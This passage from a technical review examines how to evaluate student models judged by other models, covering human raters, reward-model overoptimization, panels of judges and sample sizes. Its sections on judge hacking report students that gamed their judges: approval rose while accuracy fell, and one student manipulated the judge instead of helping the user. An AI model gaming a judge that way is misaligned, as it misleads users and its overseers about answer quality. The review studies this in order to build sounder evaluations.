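The evidence on time is weaker. For question answering, Wen and colleagues used correct answers set by groups of three to five people with no time limit. The timed raters were wrong more than 40% of the time even before training. But they were different people and also saw a model's arguments, so the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of time. The researchers didn't vary the time limit or the raters' skill.

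Specific questions change how people judge. When crowdworkers checked a list of possible errors before giving an overall score, their scores followed the errors more closely than those of people who hadn't seen the list. The clinicians' separate ratings also showed how many preferences had nothing to do with safety. Separate questions can also show where raters disagree with each other. *Designing a Robust LLM-Based Evaluation System for Agentic AI in Drug Discovery* (2026) reports a kappa of 0.54 when all the qualities it asked about are pooled. Pooling made agreement look better than the average for individual qualities, so the paper recommends comparing a model judge with people one quality at a time.

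However, raters who are asked a specific question may still be unable to answer it. Hosking and colleagues' crowdworkers were told to look facts up on Wikipedia or Google, but still missed most of the errors. Wen and colleagues' raters only had to say whether an answer was correct, and those who judged question answering earned twice as much for a right verdict as for a wrong one. Those who judged programs had relevant experience and could run the code, yet they accepted nearly half of the trained model's wrong programs. An evaluation needs raters who can check the answers and have enough time to do so.

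### What agreement with people adds

How much a human verdict adds depends on whether people would be fooled in the same cases as the model judge. Suppose that a student is equally likely to be truly better or merely more polished. A model judge reports a win 90% of the time in the first case and 50% in the second. After it reports one, the chance that the student is truly better is 64%. If human raters have the same error rates but make their mistakes independently, a win from them as well raises that chance to

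$$\frac{0.9 \times 0.9}{0.9 \times 0.9 + 0.5 \times 0.5} \approx 0.76$$

If instead polish that fools the model also fools people 90% of the time, their agreement leaves the chance at 64%.

People who judge without seeing a model judge's verdict don't share its preference for its own model family or its familiarity with a student's training data, so their agreement with it is good evidence against same-family preference and preference leakage. Votes on Chatbot Arena show that people favour some of the same features as model judges, so agreement does little to rule out an advantage from length, confidence or layout. Human support would be stronger evidence if people preferred the student's answer when it was shorter or plainer than the teacher's.

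By this standard, the human checks in *Aligner* add little, because they began with GPT-4's reasoning. The human ratings in *MACPO* are better evidence, and they make it unlikely that the student won because of a quirk of GPT-4o. But leakage was never the main worry there, because the student's training didn't use GPT-4o. The more likely bias was towards the student's longer, more detailed answers, and the human raters may well have shared it.

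## How to separate a better student from a favoured one

Human raters and model judges can both reward a long or confident answer, so a second opinion doesn't always settle whether a student is better. It helps to split the verdict into parts that need different remedies. For win rates near 50%, the parts roughly add up in percentage points:

$$\text{win rate} = 50 + \text{quality} + \text{length} + \text{style} + \text{relationship} + \text{noise}$$

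Each term is an advantage of the student over its rival. Length and style cover only the votes an answer wins beyond what its content deserves. Relationship is the extra support from a judge linked to the student through its teacher or model family. Noise comes from the choice of prompts and from verdicts that would differ on another try. (Far from 50%, it is more accurate to add the terms in log-odds.)

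Adding prompts reduces only the noise. AlpacaEval's length regression estimates the length term, and Awuni and colleagues' column comparison isolates the relationship term. The quality estimate is whatever remains, so it also includes any unmeasured bias.

### A 56% win rate that falls to 50%

Suppose that developers A, B and C each supply a weak teacher, a student and a judge. The three students are equally good, but each judge gives its own developer's student 6 extra points in any match. A paper about student A uses judge A and reports an average win rate of 56% against the other two students. The full grid looks like this:

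| | Judge A | Judge B | Judge C | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Student A | 56% | 47% | 47% | 50% |
| Student B | 47% | 56% | 47% | 50% |
| Student C | 47% | 47% | 56% | 50% |

Judge B gives student A 44% against student B and 50% against student C, an average of 47%. Across the three rows, every judge favours its own student by the same amount, so it is unlikely that judge A is simply the most perceptive of the three, though the first row alone would allow that explanation. If student A really were 4 points better than each rival, its row would be 60%, 51% and 51%, with an average of 54%.

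The biases cancel here because each rival also has a related judge. If judges B and C were unrelated to any student, student A would score 56% with judge A and 50% with each of the others, and the 52% average would still contain a third of judge A's bias. In that case it is better to leave judge A out. The grid also can't remove a preference that all three judges share. If student A wrote the longest answers and every judge scored longer answers higher, its average would stay above 50%.

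### Why training against a judge makes the bias worse

Training reinforces whatever raises the judge's score, and a longer or more confident answer may be easier to produce than a better one. Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, measured this effect with two kinds of reward model. A "gold" model with 6 billion parameters stood in for people and labelled 100,000 pairs of answers. Smaller "proxy" models, with 3 million to 3 billion parameters, learned from those labels. The researchers then optimized a language model against a proxy and tracked its scores from both the proxy and the gold model.

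The proxy's score kept rising, while the gold score rose, peaked and fell. If *d* is the square root of the KL divergence, a measure of how far the model's answers have drifted from where they started, the gold score follows

$$R_{\text{best-of-}n} = d(\alpha - \beta d) \qquad R_{\text{RL}} = d(\alpha - \beta \log d)$$

The first formula is for best-of-*n* sampling, in which the model writes *n* answers and the proxy picks one. The second is for reinforcement learning. α sets the early gain, and β sets how quickly the proxy's errors reduce it. With α = 1 and β = 0.25, the best-of-*n* gold score peaks at 1 when *d* is 2 and returns to zero when *d* is 4. Gao and colleagues chose the best-of-*n* formula using values of *n* up to 1,000, then tested it up to 60,000 and found that it still held.

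A larger proxy has a smaller β. Halving β in the example moves the peak to *d* = 4 and doubles its height, so a better judge allows more useful training before the score starts to fall. The size of the model being trained mattered much less. A 6-billion-parameter model gained less than a 1.2-billion-parameter model, but its gold score peaked after about the same drift. This is mildly reassuring for weak teaching, although the researchers compared only two sizes.

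Part of the shortfall comes from selecting high-scoring answers. If 80% of the variation in a judge's scores reflects quality and 20% reflects unrelated error, an answer that scores 2 points above average is expected to be only 1.6 points above average in quality. When quality and error are normally distributed, a higher score still means a better answer on average, so a fall in the gold score needs another explanation. Gao and colleagues mainly blame answers unlike any in the proxy's training data. For example, a proxy may have learned that longer answers are better from data that contained no extremely long ones.

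The gold model stood in for human judges but came from the same GPT-3 line as the proxies, so the experiment can't detect errors they all shared. The gap between a proxy and real people could be wider than the gap measured here.

DPO has the same problem, even though it has no separate reward model. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) found that the reinforcement-learning formula also fits DPO and similar methods, with the win rate as judged by GPT-4 serving as the gold score. Penalizing length during training did not remove the decline in win rate and may have made it worse.

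More preference data helps only slowly. Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*, used a 70-billion-parameter gold model and found that the achievable gain grows roughly as

$$\sqrt{\min(\log M,\ K)}$$

where *M* is the number of comparisons and *K* is the permitted KL divergence. If the data are the limiting factor, going from 3,000 comparisons to 300,000 raises the achievable gain by only about a quarter.

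### Students rescored by other judges

Wang (2026), in *Who Sets the Pace of Judge Hacking?*, trained small Qwen2.5 models on school mathematics with a model judge's approval as the reward. The judges saw the problem and the solution but no answer key. The table shows how the 0.5B student changed over 150 training steps, measured on 200 new problems.

| Judge used in training | Answers the judge accepted | Answers that were correct |
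|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B | 47% to 58% | 33% to 33% |
| Qwen2.5-3B | 57% to 91% | 33% to 25% |
| Llama-3.2-3B | 60% to 91% | 33% to 11% |
| OLMo-2-1B | 62% to 100% | 33% to 2% |

The wrong answers were often fluent. In one that the 7B judge accepted, a 1.5B student correctly worked out that three children had drawn 5, 8 and 28 pictures, but then added them up to 31 instead of 41.

Rewarding correct answers instead raised the 1.5B student's accuracy by 5.4 points, while none of the judges produced a clear gain. The 0.5B student did not clearly improve even when rewarded for correct answers, so its training may have been too short to teach it much. The steep falls in the table, however, came from the judges' rewards. The better a judge could tell right answers from wrong ones before training, the less the students exploited it. Wang found no good evidence that the gap in ability between judge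 and student had a separate effect, but twelve pairings are too few to rule one out.

A new judge may accept the same errors. In *More Convincing, Not More Correct* (Zhou, 2026), Qwen3-4B trained on its own verdicts, much as in the self-rewarding loops. By the end it approved 94% of its own mathematics answers, up from 72%, while its accuracy stayed at about 20%. Judges that had played no part in the training also accepted more of its wrong answers. The rate rose from 48% to 57% for a Llama judge and from 76% to 92% for a Gemma judge. Even a panel that required Qwen, Llama and Gemma to agree accepted 55% of the wrong answers, up from 44%.

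Zhou had deliberately kept accuracy low by preventing the student from reasoning step by step. When the student could reason, it got about 84% of answers right, and the gap between approval and accuracy after training was under 9 points. With fewer wrong answers, the judge had fewer to accept by mistake. Making the judge commit to its own answer before using the student's cut its acceptance of wrong answers from 72% to about 1%. This suits mathematics better than letters or advice, which have no single answer to commit to.

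Open-ended requests produced the most worrying result. In *Examining Reasoning LLMs-as-Judges in Non-Verifiable LLM Post-Training*, Liu, Yu and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned Qwen3 models to reproduce the scores of a larger judge, gpt-oss-120b, and then trained students to maximise the scores these models gave. When the fine-tuned judges scored answers without reasoning first, most students eventually got almost perfect scores from them, while the students' scores from gpt-oss-120b fell. Using a larger fine-tuned judge delayed the fall but did not prevent it.

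With imitators that had learned to reason from gpt-oss-120b, the students' scores from gpt-oss-120b kept rising. But when the researchers read 100 answers from one of these students, based on Llama-3.1-8B, they found it consistently manipulating the judge instead of helping the user, which anyone would have seen after reading a few of the answers. The student also misled GPT-4.1, which preferred it to Gemini 2.0 Flash about 90% of the time on the creative-writing part of a newer Arena-Hard. That result put the student above Gemini 2.5. Both replacement judges came from OpenAI, so a judge from another developer might have done better.

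In all three studies, a judge evaluated the student's own answers, and the student trained on those verdicts. Liu and colleagues did this for up to 1,200 steps. Geng and colleagues, and Tao and Li, instead trained their students with one round of DPO on fixed pairs, which gives a student less opportunity to learn a judge's weaknesses.

### How many human labels a judge can save

Researchers can correct a biased judge with a small set of human labels. The judge scores *N* answers, people and the judge both score another *n* chosen at random, and the average difference on the second set corrects the first:

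$$\text{estimate} = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N} \text{judge}_i + \frac{1}{n}\sum_{j=1}^{n} (\text{human}_j - \text{judge}_j)$$

Dorner, Nastl and Hardt (2024), in *Limits to scalable evaluation at the frontier*, prove a limit on what such corrections can save. Let ρ be the correlation between the judge's scores and the human ones. Even with unlimited free verdicts from the judge, and the best possible weighting of the two sets, the share of human labels still needed for the same precision is at least

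$$1-\rho^2$$

If the judge agrees with the true scores at least half the time, but no more often than the evaluated model is right, ρ² can't exceed 0.5. The judge can then reduce the number of labels needed by at most half.

Suppose a student is right 80% of the time, and the judge is also right 80% of the time, accepting 85% of right answers and rejecting 60% of wrong ones. Of every 100 answers, it rejects 12 that are wrong and 12 that are right. Because half of its rejections are mistaken, they are a poor guide to how often the student fails. The squared correlation between the judge's verdicts and the truth, ρ², is about 0.18, so a study that needed 400 human labels without the judge would still need about 330 with it.

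The proof assumes that each answer is either right or wrong, that people label a random sample, and that the correction uses the scores without modelling how they depend on the prompt. Under those conditions, the proof covers every unbiased estimate. For judges that give probabilities, Dorner and colleagues prove a similar limit for the standard correction method. The limit is less strict when judging is easier than doing the task. A judge that makes half as many mistakes as the model could reduce the number of labels needed by up to three-quarters.

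A student that has overtaken its judge usually meets the main condition, because it is right more often than the judge. Without correction, the judge may rank such students in the wrong order. Suppose a judge answers 70 of 100 yes-or-no questions correctly and marks students by whether they agree with it. One student gets those 70 and 10 others right, and a second gets those 70 and 20 others right. On the questions the judge gets wrong, every right answer counts against a student. The first student therefore scores 90 and the second only 80, although the second is better. Fine-tuned judges can also lose accuracy as students improve. *On the Shelf Life of Fine-Tuned LLM-Judges* (Singh, Xu and colleagues, 2026) found that judges trained on weaker models' answers to hard mathematics problems were about 1 to 6 points less accurate on stronger models' answers.

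For win rates, the theorem compares the judge's agreement with the student's win rate, not with its ability. It therefore doesn't apply when a judge agrees with people on 65% of pairs and the student wins only 56%. But the 1 − ρ² rule still holds. In an even contest where the judge errs equally in both directions, ρ is twice the agreement rate minus one. A judge that agrees with people on two-thirds of pairs then saves about 11% of the labels, and one that agrees on 85% saves about 49%. In Dorner and colleagues' tests with right-or-wrong scores, the possible saving exceeded half only when a leading model judged a much weaker one.

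### What a panel of judges can remove

A panel reduces the influence of any one judge, but having every judge score every answer is expensive. Zhu, Tieleman and colleagues (2026), in *CyclicJudge*, rotate the judges instead, so that each scores an equal share. They treat a score as a sum of the panel's average, the difficulty of the prompt, chance in the model's answer, the judge's usual strictness and leftover noise. The variance of a model's average score is then

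$$\frac{\sigma^2_{\text{prompt}}}{n}+\frac{\sigma^2_{\text{answer}}}{nm}+\frac{\sigma^2_{\text{noise}}}{nmK}+\frac{\sigma^2_{\text{judge}}}{K}\cdot\frac{K_{\text{all}}-K}{K_{\text{all}}-1}$$

for *n* prompts, *m* answers to each, and *K* judges drawn at random from a panel of *K*<sub>all</sub>. The last term, which comes from the judges, disappears when every judge on the panel takes an equal part.

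The choice of judge had a large effect when five models answered the 80 questions of MT-Bench and scored one another out of 10. For Qwen 2.5 7B, changing the judge typically moved the average score by about 1 point, while all other sources of chance together moved it by about 0.2. Qwen tied for first place when it was the judge but came last when the full panel judged. With five verdicts per question, a single randomly chosen judge picked a different winner from the full panel 51% of the time. Rotating the judges cut this to 20%.

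Rotation makes the result match the panel's average, but that average can be wrong. Hossain, Yousefi and Lim (2026), in *Agreement Overstates Evidence*, measured how often judges make the same mistakes. Across ten judges, the average correlation between two judges' errors was 0.21. A standard formula gives the number of independent judges that would be equally informative:

$$\frac{k}{1+(k-1)r} = \frac{10}{1+9\times 0.21} \approx 3.5$$

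At that correlation, even an unlimited number of judges would provide less information than five independent ones. In up to 28% of comparisons, one system looked significantly better only when the analysis ignored the judges' shared errors. Errors were more strongly correlated among the most accurate judges, including those from different companies. *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes* (2026) reports that nine judges from seven families were equivalent to about 2.2 independent votes on tests of whether one sentence follows from another.

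Judges that make the same mistakes can appear to apply the same standard. *The Geometry of LLM-as-Judge* (Mukherjee, Hamna and colleagues, 2026) compared five model judges with three human raters on answers in eight Indian languages, using average correlations between pairs of scorers.

| What they scored | Two people | Two judges | A judge and a person |
|---|---|---|---|
| Whether the language was acceptable | 0.36 | 0.36 | 0.21 |
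| Whether the answer made things up | 0.36 | 0.35 | 0.24 |
| Whether it met checkable requirements | 0.47 | 0.53 | 0.42 |

On the first two questions, the model judges agreed with one another about as often as people agreed with one another, but they agreed with people much less. Averaging over more judges moved the result closer to the judges' shared opinion, not to people's opinion. The gap between judges and people was much smaller for requirements that can be checked. The data cover one kind of task in languages where models may be weaker, so the gap may be a different size for English chat. Still, a student that every judge on a panel prefers may be better only by the standard those judges share.

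### A minimal test

A paper that claims a win could check it in five steps:

1. Save the student's answers and its rival's to about 550 prompts that played no part in training or in choosing the final version. The rival should match the claim: the teacher, the starting model or a copy trained on human labels.
2. Have three model judges from different developers compare every pair in both orders. None should be related to the teacher, the student, the rival or any judge used in training. If no such judges are available, test several students and judges in a grid like the one above.
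3. Have people compare the same pairs without seeing the judges' verdicts or the models' names. Give them the time and expertise to check facts.
4. Report the result separately for pairs in which the student's answer was the shorter one.
5. Test both models on a related task with checkable answers.

The figure of 550 comes from the usual formula for an 80% chance of detecting a true win rate *p* at the 5% significance level:

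$$n \approx \frac{(1.96+0.84)^2\times 0.25}{(p-0.5)^2} = \frac{1.96}{(p-0.5)^2}$$

| True win rate among human raters | Prompts needed |
|---|---|
| 54% | 1,225 |
| 56% | 545 |
| 60% | 196 |
| 64% | 100 |
| 70% | 49 |

The 100 prompts common in this literature can therefore reliably detect only leads of about 14 points or more. With 550 prompts, the margin of error is about ±4 points, so the test can distinguish a 56% win rate from a tie but not from 53%. Narrowing the margin to ±2 points would take about 2,400 prompts. Estimates from the subset in step 4 are less precise. If the student's answer is shorter in a quarter of the pairs, the test can reliably detect only leads of about 12 points or more.

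Money is better spent on one rating for each of many prompts than on several ratings for each of fewer. Suppose each rater recognizes the better answer 75% of the time, and the student's answer is truly better on 62% of prompts. With one rating per prompt, the student would win 56% of the time, and distinguishing that from 50% would take about 545 prompts. With a majority vote of three raters, the student would win about 58% of the time, which would take only 290 prompts but nearly 870 ratings. It is still worth having a small subset rated twice to measure how often raters disagree.

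The model judges would give 3,300 cheap verdicts. The correction described above would reduce the human ratings needed from 545 to about 485 if the model judges agree with people on two-thirds of pairs, or to about 280 if they agree on 85%.

For the checkable task, the number of questions needed depends on how often exactly one of the two models is right. If that happens on 20% of questions, detecting a 5-point gain in accuracy requires about 630 questions. The 1,319 test problems in GSM8K would then be enough to detect a gain of about 3.5 points.
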